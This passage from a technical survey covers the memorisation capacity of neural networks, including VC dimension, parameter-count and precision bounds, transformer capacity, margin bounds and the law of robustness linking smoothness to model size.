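The definition of V requires a model to fit every labelling of just one well-chosen set of points. In training, the sample is given and has one labelling, so a model may fit more or fewer than V labels. For example, linear classifiers with V = d can fit half of all labellings of 2d points, while lines in the plane have V = 3 but cannot fit the labels +, −, + on three points in a row.

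The number of labels a model can fit can differ enormously between sets of inputs. For example, a classifier with a single parameter w that outputs the sign of sin(πwx) can fit any labels on the inputs 2, 4, 8, …, 2ⁿ. The binary digits of w after the point are 1 for each label −1 and 0 for each label +1, in order, followed by a final 1. The labels −1, +1, −1 give w = 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875, and the sines at 2, 4 and 8 are then negative, positive and negative. This works for any n, so the VC dimension is infinite. But on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of w produces the labels +1, +1, −1, +1.

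The VC dimension limits how well a class can fit random labels. A class with VC dimension V produces at most (n choose 0) + … + (n choose V) labellings of any n points, so the share of all labellings it can fit is at most the probability of getting V or fewer heads in n fair coin flips. *On the Annealed VC Entropy for Margin Classifiers* concludes that the class can fit only an exponentially small share once n exceeds 2V, and that linear classifiers attain this limit.

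For networks, theorists usually study memorisation capacity, which is stricter than the VC dimension. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) defines it as the minimum size at which a model can fit every labelling of every set of n points, usually with some condition on the points. A model that can do this shatters at least one set of n points, so any upper bound on the VC dimension gives a lower bound on the size needed.

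### Networks with about one parameter per label

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. In 1988 Baum showed that one hidden layer of ⌈n/d⌉ such neurons can produce any yes-or-no labelling of n points in general position, a result that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) review in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. The construction divides the points with the less common label into groups of d. Each group lies on a hyperplane that misses every other point and need not pass through the origin. Two neurons with parallel boundaries, one just on each side of the hyperplane, mark out a thin slab that contains only that group. The less common label has at most n/2 points, so the slabs need about n/d neurons in total.

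For a dataset the size of CIFAR10, with 50,000 inputs of 3,072 coordinates each, Baum's theorem requires only 17 neurons. But each neuron has 3,072 incoming weights, so the network has about 52,000 weights, roughly one per label. The slabs must also be thin enough to exclude all the other points, so moving an input slightly off the hyperplane can change the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiments, gave a construction that works for any distinct points and any real-valued labels. It uses the ReLU function max(0, z), the usual non-linearity in current networks, and 2n + d parameters:

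1. Choose a direction a, given by d numbers, along which the n points have different positions zᵢ = a·xᵢ, and number the points in increasing order of position.
2. Choose n cutoffs b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ < … < bₙ < zₙ. Neuron j outputs max(0, a·x − bⱼ), which is zero at every point before the j-th.
3. Choose n output weights in order. The first gives the first point its label, the second corrects the value at the second point without affecting the first, and so on.

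The CIFAR10 training set would need 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on it. But the resulting function is steep. If the points lie within distance R of the origin and a has length 1, all n positions lie on a segment of length 2R. With random labels, about half of the neighbouring pairs have opposite labels, so at least one such pair is no more than about 4R/n apart. The function must change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about n/(2R).

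A network that can memorise any set of n distinct points needs at least (n−1)/2 parameters, or about one for every two labels, by a 1997 theorem of Sontag that Kajitsuka and Sato cite. It needs this many because some of the points may lie very close together. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the number of parameters needed still grows in proportion to n if the minimum distance between points is exponentially small in n.

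### About √n parameters for separated points

If the points are not that close together, far fewer parameters are enough. Suppose that all inputs have length at most r, that any two are at least δ apart, and that d is fixed. Vardi and colleagues constructed a ReLU network only 12 neurons wide that memorises any such set with about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network works in three stages:

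1. It projects the inputs onto a line and stretches the line until any two points are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of its position now identifies each point.
2. It divides the line into about √n intervals with about √n points each. Two long integers belong to each interval. One strings together the binary positions of the interval's points, and the other strings together their labels. The network finds the interval of the current input and passes on its two integers.
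3. It reads the position integer a few digits at a time. When the digits match the current input, it reads the corresponding digits of the label integer and outputs them.

The network reads the digits by repeatedly applying a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A small group of ReLU neurons can compute this function, and each application exposes one more binary digit. The depth of the second stage grows with the number of intervals, and that of the third grows with the number of digits per integer. Fewer intervals mean longer integers, so the total depth is smallest when both numbers are near √n.

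The result is nearly optimal. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters is at most of order p², so a network needs at least about √n parameters to shatter even one set of n points. Memorising every separated set therefore takes hardly more parameters than shattering a single convenient one.

Deeper networks can memorise the same number of labels with fewer parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, constructed memorising networks with adjustable width and depth. If 1/δ grows no faster than a power of n, width times depth has to be about √n, again up to logarithms. The number of parameters is about width² × depth, so for a fixed product of width and depth, it falls as the network gets deeper. Ignoring constants, a million labels take a million parameters in one layer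 of width 1,000, but only 10,000 parameters in 100 layers of width 10.

These networks only have to give the right label at the training points. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows that if each label must also hold within a very small radius of its point, the number of parameters needed to fit n labels stays near √n, and that it rises as the radius grows.

### Why the precision of the parameters matters

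Random yes-or-no labels for n points carry n bits of information, and √n ordinary parameters cannot hold them. Vardi and colleagues' network uses much longer integers. For 10,000 points in the unit ball in 10 dimensions, at least 0.01 apart, each position takes 40 binary digits, so the integer that stores the positions for an interval of 100 points needs 4,000 binary digits. A standard parameter has 16 or 32.

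Vardi and colleagues proved that such precision is unavoidable. A network with p parameters of B bits each can be described using B bits per parameter for the values and about 2 log p bits per parameter for which neurons each weight connects, so there are at most 2^O(pB + p log p) such networks. Fitting every assignment of two labels to n points requires at least 2ⁿ different networks, so n is at most of order pB + p log p. With a million points and 1,000 parameters, each parameter therefore needs about 1,000 bits, up to constants. Conversely, about n/B parameters of B bits are enough, for any B up to √n. Beyond √n bits, extra precision doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed, because the p² limit on the VC dimension applies at any precision.

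The number of parameters, p, is by itself a poor guide to how many random labels a model can fit. The sine classifier has only one parameter, w, but its capacity is unlimited because w can have unlimited digits. A bound for finite classes uses log|F|, the number of bits needed to specify one function in the class F, and p is a good proxy for this only when the precision of each parameter is fixed.

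Theorems for real-valued parameters need a substitute for fixed precision. Peter's quantity Q is roughly p times a logarithm, and the substitute is the product WJ inside that logarithm, where W is the size of the parameter region and J is the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. In the √n construction, changing the last digits of a weight with about √n digits can change a label, so WJ is at least about 2 to the power √n. Its logarithm is then at least about √n, and Q is at least about √n × √n = n. The network therefore counts as large in a theorem stated in terms of Q, even though it has few parameters.

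Trained networks do not seem to exploit precision in this way. Morris and colleagues measured only a 9% increase in capacity per parameter when they doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits. There is less theory for convolutional networks, the type that memorised CIFAR10. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) identifies only one earlier result on their capacity, by Nguyen and Hein.

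### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of tokens, and their attention layers combine information across the sequence. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that about √n parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of n sequences, if the vectors representing different tokens are well separated. This count is again optimal up to logarithmic factors. The length of the sequences hardly matters, because the same parameters process every position. If each of the ℓ tokens in a sequence needs its own label, the count rises to about √(ℓn). They conclude that attention needs few parameters to identify a sequence, and that the feed-forward layers, which attach the labels, are the bottleneck.

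*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) finds that the number of parameters a transformer needs to memorise some sets of n sequences is proportional to n, whether or not it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The bit argument also gives a linear count for parameters of fixed precision.

An experiment from October 2026 seems at first to do better than either count allows. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest width at which a model learned every fact. Over 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Their statistical tests rejected the other growth laws they tried, including a power law. A one-layer model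 of width k has 12k² + 15k parameters apart from its embedding table, so the number of these parameters needed to learn n facts grows only as (log n)².

The embedding table holds k trained numbers for each entity and relation, and the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. Since n random facts carry at least n bits, (log n)² parameters of fixed precision cannot hold them once n is large, so most of the information must be in the table. The total number of parameters, including the table, therefore did not grow logarithmically, and the result is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

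Basareh and colleagues attribute the linear growth in earlier experiments to short training and limited tuning. Training time clearly matters. In measurements they cite from Allen-Zhu and Li, a model stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 passes in their own experiments. Their growth rate is not directly comparable with figures in bits per parameter, because they count the embedding table separately.

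### Linear classifiers with a margin

For linear classifiers, stability limits memorisation with no assumption about the inputs except that they are bounded. Let w have length 1. The distance from x to the boundary is then |w·x|, so a classifier that fits the labels with margin γ satisfies σᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at every training point. If all points lie within distance R of the origin, and if for each of the 2ⁿ labellings some w fits it with margin γ, then

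n ≤ R²/γ²

Abernethy and LeJeune (2015), in *Margin Theory*, give a short proof by averaging over the labellings:

1. Fix a labelling σ and a w that fits it with margin γ. Adding up the n inequalities gives nγ ≤ w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ).
2. Since w has length 1, the right-hand side is at most the length of the vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. The squared length of this vector is therefore at least n²γ² for every σ.
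3. Now let σ be coin flips. In the expected squared length, the cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) average to zero, which leaves the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖², at most nR².
4. Hence n²γ² ≤ nR², and dividing by nγ² gives the bound.

The bound is exact for n perpendicular vectors of length R, for which w = (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/(R√n) has margin R/√n. If the boundary may have an offset, the limit is ⌈R²/γ²⌉ + 1 points. Earlier proofs of this limit assumed that the most favourable arrangement is a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Hush and Scovel (2001) proved this in *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers*.

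If R = 1, γ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, linear classifiers without a margin can fit every labelling of 3,072 points in general position and half of the labellings of 6,144. With the margin, they can fit every labelling of at most 100 points, and a higher dimension would not raise this limit. The proof also covers random labels on a larger sample. If a share q of the labellings can be fitted with margin γ, the expected squared length is at least qn²γ², so q is at most R²/(nγ²). With 50,000 points, q is at most 0.2%.

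The effect on generalisation bounds is large. *Support Vector Machines* (Mohri) gives two bounds on the gap between training and population error, one that depends on the dimension and one that depends on the margin. In this example, with 50,000 training points, the main term is about 0.68 in the first bound and about 0.09 in the second. In the second bound, a training point counts as an error if it lies closer than γ to the boundary, even on the correct side.

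The first step of the proof relies on the classifier being linear. For a linear function, the sum of the signed outputs, σ₁(w·x₁) + … + σₙ(w·xₙ), is the output at a single vector, the signed sum of the inputs. Because the signs are coin flips, the inputs largely cancel in this sum, whatever w is. For a non-linear f, the signs and the sum cannot be moved inside the function, so cancellation among the inputs does not restrict its outputs. As Mohri notes, the argument extends to classifiers that are linear in some fixed transformation of the inputs, but the margin is then a distance between transformed inputs. An input can be far from the boundary in the original space and very close to it after the transformation.

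In high dimensions, a nearest-neighbour rule can fit arbitrary labels on far more points than a linear classifier with the same margin. Suppose we add points to the unit ball in d dimensions, each at least ½ from all the others, until no more fit. Balls of radius ½ around the points then cover the unit ball, and each has 2⁻ᵈ times the unit ball's volume, so there are at least 2ᵈ points. The nearest-neighbour rule fits any labels on them with a margin of at least ¼ at every point. For d = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ points, whereas a linear classifier through the origin with the same margin can fit every labelling of at most 16 points.

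## Smooth functions on Gaussian and spherical inputs

A nearest-neighbour rule can memorise very many well-separated points with a good margin, but it has to store every coordinate of every point, which takes nd numbers for n points in d dimensions. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model also needs about nd parameters to fit random labels smoothly on n Gaussian inputs, or on any other inputs that satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. This is roughly d times as many as it needs to fit the labels without the smoothness requirement.

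### Why smooth functions are nearly constant

Inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

where E f is the average of f over the inputs. The values of f then rarely differ from their average by more than a few times L√(c/d), a range that shrinks as the dimension grows.

The standard example is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d in each coordinate, for which c = 1. These inputs have length close to 1, and two of them are usually about √2 apart. If d = 1,000 and L = 1, f differs from its average by 0.2 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−20), or about 4 in a billion.

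The unit sphere shows why this happens. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 1,000, about 99.8% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator x₁ = 0, and the same is true of every other equator. We can enlarge any set that fills half of the sphere by adding every point within a distance t of it. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem in geometry, implies that the enlarged set is smallest when the original set is a half-sphere. Even then, it covers almost the whole sphere once t is a few times 1/√d.

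A function f is at or below its median on at least half of the sphere. Almost every other point is within distance t of this set, so if f has Lipschitz constant L, it exceeds its median by at most Lt at those points. The same argument, applied to the set where f is at or above its median, shows that f is rarely much below it.

Bubeck and Sellke list other distributions that satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate c:

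- the uniform distribution on a solid cube of diameter 1
- a Gaussian vector plus an independent random vector of small length
- strongly log-concave distributions, for which the logarithm of the density curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction
- curved surfaces with enough positive (Ricci) curvature, on which the dimension of the surface takes the place of d.

The constant c depends on the scale of the inputs. As Peter notes, applying a map with Lipschitz constant M to the inputs multiplies c by M², so doubling every input quadruples c. Inputs in two distant clusters violate the condition, because a smooth function can be +1 on one cluster and −1 on the other.

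Von Berg and colleagues point out that, for functions with values between −1 and 1, isoperimetry improves on the general bound given earlier when L is below √(d/c).

Smooth functions can still memorise random points on the sphere, because the points are far apart. Such a function can be zero except for a narrow bump at each training point. But isoperimetry applies to a function chosen before the inputs are drawn, and the bumps have to be placed afterwards. The question is therefore how many functions a class must contain for one of them to have bumps in the right places.

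### One function, then a whole class

Bubeck and Sellke start with a single fixed function f. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and f must equal the label at every training point.

1. The average of f is either at least 0 or below 0. Suppose that it is at least 0. Then f can equal −1 only where it is at least 1 below its average, which has probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)).
2. About half of the n labels are −1, and f has to take this rare value at every one of those points. The inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply. The result is about exp(−nd/(4cL²)) if L is well below √d.
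3. If the average of f is below 0, the same argument applies to the label +1.

Any fixed function with values −1 and +1 matches n labels set by fair coin flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the inputs, so a class needs about 2ⁿ functions to have a good chance of containing a match. Isoperimetry makes the probability far smaller for a smooth function. With d = 1,000, L = 1 and c = 1, the probability is about exp(−250n), so the class needs about exp(250n) functions.

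The next step is a union bound. The probability that at least one function in a class F fits is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Leaving out constants, this is

|F| exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log|F| − nd/L² )

A fit is therefore very unlikely unless L is at least about √(nd/log|F|).

The full theorem also covers functions that fit only part of the noise. As before, g(x) is the true average label at x and σ² is the noise level. The labels and the values of f lie between −1 and 1, and zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ) is the noise in the i-th label.

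1. Expanding the squared error gives the average of zᵢ², plus twice the average of zᵢ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)), plus a term that cannot be negative. In a large sample, the average of zᵢ² is close to σ² and the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero. The error can then be ε below σ² only if the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) is at least ε/4, which means that f correlates with the noise.
2. Split f(xᵢ) into its average E f and its deviation from that average. The first part multiplies the average noise, which is close to zero, so it contributes less than ε/8 for all functions at once.
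3. The deviations must supply the other ε/8. Isoperimetry limits each of them to about L√(c/d). Multiplying by the noise gives terms that average to zero, so the mean of n such terms is only about L√(c/(nd)). The probability that it reaches ε/8 is at most 2 exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)).

For a finite class F of functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, a union bound then gives

P( some f in F fits ε below the noise level ) ≤ 4 exp( −nε²/512 ) + 2 exp( log|F| − ε²nd/(10⁴cL²) )

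The first term covers samples in which the noise is unusually small or happens to correlate with g or with a constant, and it doesn't depend on the class. Only the last step of the proof uses isoperimetry, which puts the factor d in the second term.

### From a finite class to p parameters

A model with p real-valued parameters represents infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke place a grid over its parameters. The grid is fine enough that, for every function in the class, some function on the grid differs from it by at most ε/8 at every input. Replacing a function by its neighbour on the grid then reduces the fit by at most half, or ε/2. The grid uses only parameter settings whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L, because the theorem for finite classes applies only to such functions. It needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ points, where W is again the size of the parameter region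 and J is the sensitivity of the output to the parameters, so the logarithm of the number of points is at most p log(1 + 60WJ/ε).

The resulting law of robustness is that, with high probability, every function in the class that fits well below the noise level has

L ≥ about √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. Peter gives a version with explicit constants. If nε² is at least 4,096 log(16/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every function that fits ε below the noise level satisfies

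L ≥ (ε/512) √( nd/(cQ) )

where Q is again p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ). Peter also proved that a model whose Q is below about nε²/1,000 is very unlikely to fit ε below the noise level at all, whether smoothly or not.

The same proof bounds the Rademacher complexity. For a finite class with Lipschitz constant at most L and values between −1 and 1, Bubeck and Sellke obtain

Rad(F) ≤ constant × max( 1/√n, L √( c log|F| / (nd) ) )

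Without isoperimetry, the bound for finite classes is of order √(log|F|/n), and the new bound is about L√(c/d) times that. For a model with ten parameters per training example, √(p/n) is about 3.2, which is useless as a bound. If d = 1,000 and L = c = 1, the extra factor reduces it to about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. For inputs like these, restricting a class to smooth functions therefore makes the generalisation bound useful, as long as p is well below nd/L². The bound holds for any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction does.

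### An example with 50,000 points

Suppose there are n = 50,000 Gaussian inputs in d = 1,000 dimensions, with coin-flip labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives these minimum Lipschitz constants for a function that memorises the labels:

| Parameters | Minimum L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (p = n) | 32 |
| 500,000 | 10 |
| 5,000,000 | 3.2 |
| 50,000,000 (p = nd) | 1 |

Two inputs with opposite labels are usually about 1.4 apart, so no function can memorise the labels with L much below 1.4, however large the model is. The law therefore permits a model with p = nd to achieve the smoothest fit that the inputs allow. Bubeck and Sellke also describe functions that come close to the law's lower bound on L at every size between about n and nd parameters, so adding parameters in this range does make a smoother fit possible.

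With the proven constants, however, the theorem gives no useful bound at this size. For a perfect fit (ε = 1) with δ = 0.01, WJ = 1,000,000 and p = n, Q is about 884,000 and Peter's bound is L ≥ 0.015, far below the 1.4 that the distances between points already require. With the same WJ and p = n, the bound would exceed 1.4 only above about 9 million dimensions. Peter does not claim that the constants are the best possible. The theorem is more informative about how L must change with n, d and p than about the L of any particular network.

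L also measures only the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit random labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient, for example if it is flat except for a few steep bumps. A lower bound on L therefore doesn't imply that predictions at a typical new input are fragile. The trade-off also depends on the measure of smoothness. They cite a result that, when smoothness is measured by the Barron norm, a two-layer network can have nearly the smallest possible size and the smallest possible norm at once.

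### The role of noise in the labels

The law imposes no restriction when the labels have no noise, and only a weak one when they have little. If 1% of the labels are wrong, σ² is about 0.04, so ε is also about 0.04 for a perfect fit. In the version above, the minimum L is proportional to ε, so it is about 25 times lower than for coin flips. Bubeck and Sellke proved a sharper version for small σ, with ε/σ in place of ε. Here ε/σ is about 0.2, so the minimum is only about five times lower, apart from constants.

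Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that support early stopping.

### Why the weights must be bounded

The law depends on the size of the weights through the product WJ. A network's output can change very quickly with its weights, because each layer multiplies the effect of the one before. For a network with D layers, J can grow like the D-th power of the weights and the parameter count, so log J is proportional to D. The minimum L is then about √(nd/(Dp)). The factor D nearly disappears if the layers together cannot stretch a vector by more than a polynomial factor.

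Even large weights weaken the bound only slightly, because their size enters through a logarithm. Training a huge network and then compressing it does not avoid the law either. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, Bubeck and Sellke replace p log(WJ/ε) with roughly s log(pWJ/ε), so the original network's size p also enters only through a logarithm.

Without any limit on the weights, the law can fail completely. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter:

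1. They divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells according to the signs of the coordinates, leaving out points that have some coordinate very close to zero. At most a tenth of the sphere is left out.
2. Points in different cells are now far enough apart that any assignment of −1 and +1 to the cells extends to a function on the whole sphere whose Lipschitz constant is of order d^(3/2).
3. There are 2^(2ᵈ) such assignments. The network contains a function for each, and the value of the parameter selects one of them.
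4. If n is at most 2ᵈ/100, most of the training points are alone in their cells. With high probability, one of the functions then matches at least three quarters of the random labels.

In 100 dimensions, these functions have Lipschitz constants of about 100,000. With one parameter and the largest allowed n, the law would require a constant of about 10¹⁵. The parameter has to range up to 2^(2ᵈ), so it holds about 2ᵈ bits, more than enough to encode all n labels. The example is artificial because it relies on a non-linearity that Bubeck and Sellke prove to exist but cannot write down. They leave open whether ReLU networks allow something similar.

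### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) first conjectured the law for two-layer networks, in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered random points on the sphere, or Gaussian points, with coin-flip labels. They conjectured that every such network with k neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), for any weights and any Lipschitz activation function (the non-linearity applied by each neuron). Such a network has about kd parameters, so this is the same rate as √(nd/p).

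Constructions going back to Baum fit the labels with about n/d neurons, and the conjecture then requires L to be about √d. For L to be of order 1, the network needs about n neurons, one for each data point. For 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, this means about 50 neurons with L near 32, or about 50,000 neurons with L near 1.

Bubeck and colleagues trained networks of both sizes on random data, using the largest gradient at randomly chosen points as a proxy for L. As the dimension d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant with k = n and grew roughly in proportion to √d with k = 10n/d, as the conjecture predicts. They proved the conjecture when n is about equal to d. For larger n, they proved a version that replaces L with an upper bound computed from the weights.

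*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) resolved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights, a case that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers. The conjecture remained open for arbitrary weights, and the three-layer example gave some reason to doubt it in that case.

In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithm for all piecewise-linear activations, which include ReLU. For m ReLU neurons, fitting ε below the noise level requires

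L ≥ constant × ε √( n / ((m+1) log(C(m+1)nd/ε)) )

where C is another constant. The inputs can be Gaussian, or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions.

With unbounded weights, no finite grid covers the parameters. But very different weights can produce the same function. Two neurons with output weights of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel exactly if they are otherwise identical. Shmalo therefore places the grid over the functions that the networks compute:

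1. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other, so the network's output has a kink along that hyperplane. Shmalo merges neurons that share a hyperplane and rewrites the network so that each remaining neuron has an input weight vector of length 1 and an output weight α.
2. Pick a point on one neuron's hyperplane that is on no other neuron's hyperplane. Near that point, all the other neurons are linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope of the output by exactly α.
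3. A function with Lipschitz constant L has slopes between −L and L, so α is between −2L and 2L.
4. The rewritten weights therefore lie in a bounded region, however large the original ones were. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about md times a logarithm, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke.

On the sphere, the limit on α also depends on how far the hyperplane is from the centre. The argument fails on a circle, where each kink consists of two points and several kinks can nearly cancel. It also fails for smooth activations, which have no kinks. Two smooth neurons with slightly different offsets and huge output weights of opposite sign can add up to a function that changes slowly, and merging does not remove them.

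Since the proof counts kinks, redundant neurons don't weaken the bound. A network with a million neurons but only 100 distinct hyperplanes satisfies the same bound as one with 100 neurons.

It is not known whether the logarithm is necessary. The conjecture is also open for other activations, except in special cases. Shmalo proved the conjecture without the logarithm for a network with one neuron and any Lipschitz activation, when n is sufficiently large compared with d.

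Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth fits. The measured L was 5.5 with 24 neurons, 4.9 with 96 and 4.8 with 384, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 1.4 to 0.7. These results are consistent with the law, but L fell more slowly than the law permits. The penalty controlled L only indirectly, so smoother fits may exist.

### Models that stay unstable at any size

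The law is a necessary condition, and a model with more than nd parameters may still fit its data with a very unstable function. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that this happens for one common type of model and not for another. They measured the sensitivity of a function f at a new random input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖ × ‖∇f(z)‖

where ∇f(z) is the gradient. Moving z by 1% of its length changes the output by up to about 0.01 × S(z). Unlike L, this quantity describes the function at a typical input.

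The first model, random features, is a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights fixed and trains only the output weights. With many more neurons than training points or dimensions, it fits the labels exactly. Bombari and colleagues proved that its sensitivity is then at least of order n^(1/6), and that adding more neurons does not lower this bound. In their proof, the overlap between the gradient at z and the features of the training points grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The factor by which the fitted output weights scale this overlap shrinks at the same rate, so the number of neurons cancels.

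The theorem requires noisy labels and inputs on a sphere that satisfy isoperimetry, with n well below d^(3/2). The activation's slope must also have a nonzero average over Gaussian inputs, which is true for tanh but not for x². The n^(1/6) growth is slow, reaching only 10 for a million examples, but adding neurons doesn't remove it.

The second model, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, is the linear approximation of a two-layer network around its random initial weights. For activations that are symmetric about zero, such as x², its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm, if the network has at least about n neurons. This bound matches the law, so the model becomes stable when p is well above nd. The theorem also assumes at most order d neurons, so it covers only samples of up to about d points.

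In experiments with 1,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the sensitivity of the random-features model kept falling as neurons were added when the activation was x², but levelled off when it was tanh. The NTK model showed the same difference. Whether a model can memorise smoothly therefore depends on its architecture and the solution reached by training, as well as on the number of parameters.

### Other losses

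Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extended the law to a family of losses that includes both cross-entropy and squared error. Each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ:

D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ∇φ(ŷ)·(y − ŷ)

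This is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at the prediction ŷ. Taking φ(y) = ‖y‖² gives squared error, and φ(y) = Σ yⱼ log yⱼ gives cross-entropy for one-hot labels.

For every loss of this form, the best prediction at an input is the true average label there, so the noise level is again the expected loss of predicting that average. The loss of any other function is the sum of a noise term, a nonnegative term, and terms that average to zero. As with squared error, isoperimetry is needed for only one of these terms.

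Das and colleagues proved that a model with K outputs can fit ε below the noise level only if L is at least of order (ε/K)√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. This general bound is ten times weaker with ten classes than with one output. They proved a stronger bound for cross-entropy, which also requires the true and predicted probabilities to be bounded away from zero. Uniformly random labels meet this condition for the true probabilities, but a network that becomes almost certain of each training label violates it for the predicted ones.

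## Classifiers with yes-or-no outputs on the same inputs

The law of robustness for smooth functions measures stability by the Lipschitz constant, which a classifier that jumps from −1 to +1 doesn't have. Von Berg and colleagues proved a similar law for classifiers, with class stability S in place of the Lipschitz constant. Under isoperimetry, their law implies that memorising random labels with S of order 1 requires about nd parameters. On Gaussian or spherical inputs, however, only classifiers that give almost every input the same label have such a large S.

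### Why the Lipschitz constant fails

A gap between the classes means that the classifier need not jump, but Liu and Hansen (2025) show in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* that this doesn't help much. If every input below −a has the label 0, every input above a has the label 1, and no inputs lie in between, the Lipschitz constant is 1/(2a), which can grow without limit as new data narrow the gap. Changing the label 1 to 1,000 also makes the constant 1,000 times larger, although the task is the same.

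Measuring stability by the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score has a drawback. As noted earlier, rescaling the score changes the constant but no prediction. Suppose a score equals the random label, −1 or +1, at every training point and has a Lipschitz constant of 30. Dividing the score by 1,000 reduces the constant to 0.03. The law for smooth functions still holds, because the new score is −0.001 or +0.001 at every training point, so its squared error is close to 1 and it no longer fits the labels. But its sign still matches the label at every training point, so the classifier still memorises the labels.

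### Class stability

Liu and Hansen introduced class stability to compare discontinuous classifiers. They integrate the distance to the decision boundary over a region and treat everything outside the region as an extra class. Von Berg and colleagues instead average the distance over the distribution of inputs and ignore points outside the region.

Three of Liu and Hansen's examples show how the measure behaves. With x uniform between −1 and 1, and von Berg and colleagues' definition:

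- The classifier that outputs the sign of x has S = 0.5.
- Reversing its answer at the two points −0.5 and 0.5 lowers S to about 0.19.
- Reversing its answer at every irrational number gives S = 0, because inputs with the other label lie arbitrarily close to every x.

The two exceptional points in the second example cut S by more than half, even though a random input never lands on them. Liu and Hansen therefore define a second version of S that ignores exceptions of zero volume. The three classifiers are equally stable under that version.

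For this second version, they proved that stable networks exist. Given any measurable classifier on a closed and bounded region, and any finite list of points off its decision boundary, some neural network agrees with the classifier at all the listed points, disagrees with it only on a set of tiny volume, and is almost as stable. A network can therefore copy a nearest-neighbour rule, including its labels at all n training points, and be almost as stable as the rule. But the theorem doesn't limit the network's size, so it doesn't show how many parameters stable memorisation needs.

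### A Rademacher bound for stable classifiers

Von Berg and colleagues' theorem covers a finite class F of classifiers on a bounded region, with inputs that satisfy isoperimetry with constant c. Every classifier in F must have class stability above some S > 0, and log|F| must be at least n. The first part of the theorem is

Rad(F) ≤ K₁ max{ 1/√n, (√c/S) × log|F| / (n√d) }

where K₁ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The second part has two more conditions. The region must be path-connected, meaning that a path within it joins any two of its points, and the inputs labelled +1 must form a closed set. Then

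Rad(F) ≤ K₂ max{ 1/√n, (√c/S) √( log|F| / (nd) ), 2 exp( −dS²/(8c) ) }

Both bounds shrink as S grows. The middle term of the second bound is the one Bubeck and Sellke obtained for smooth functions, with 1/S in place of L.

For example, suppose d = 784, c = 1, S = 0.5 and log|F| = 10n. Ignoring constants, the first bound is about 0.71 and the second about 0.23, compared with 3.2 for the bound that uses only the number of functions.

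With more than two classes, von Berg and colleagues compare each class with all the others, which multiplies the first bound by the number of classes.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that a classifier is constant near any input with a large margin. For the first part:

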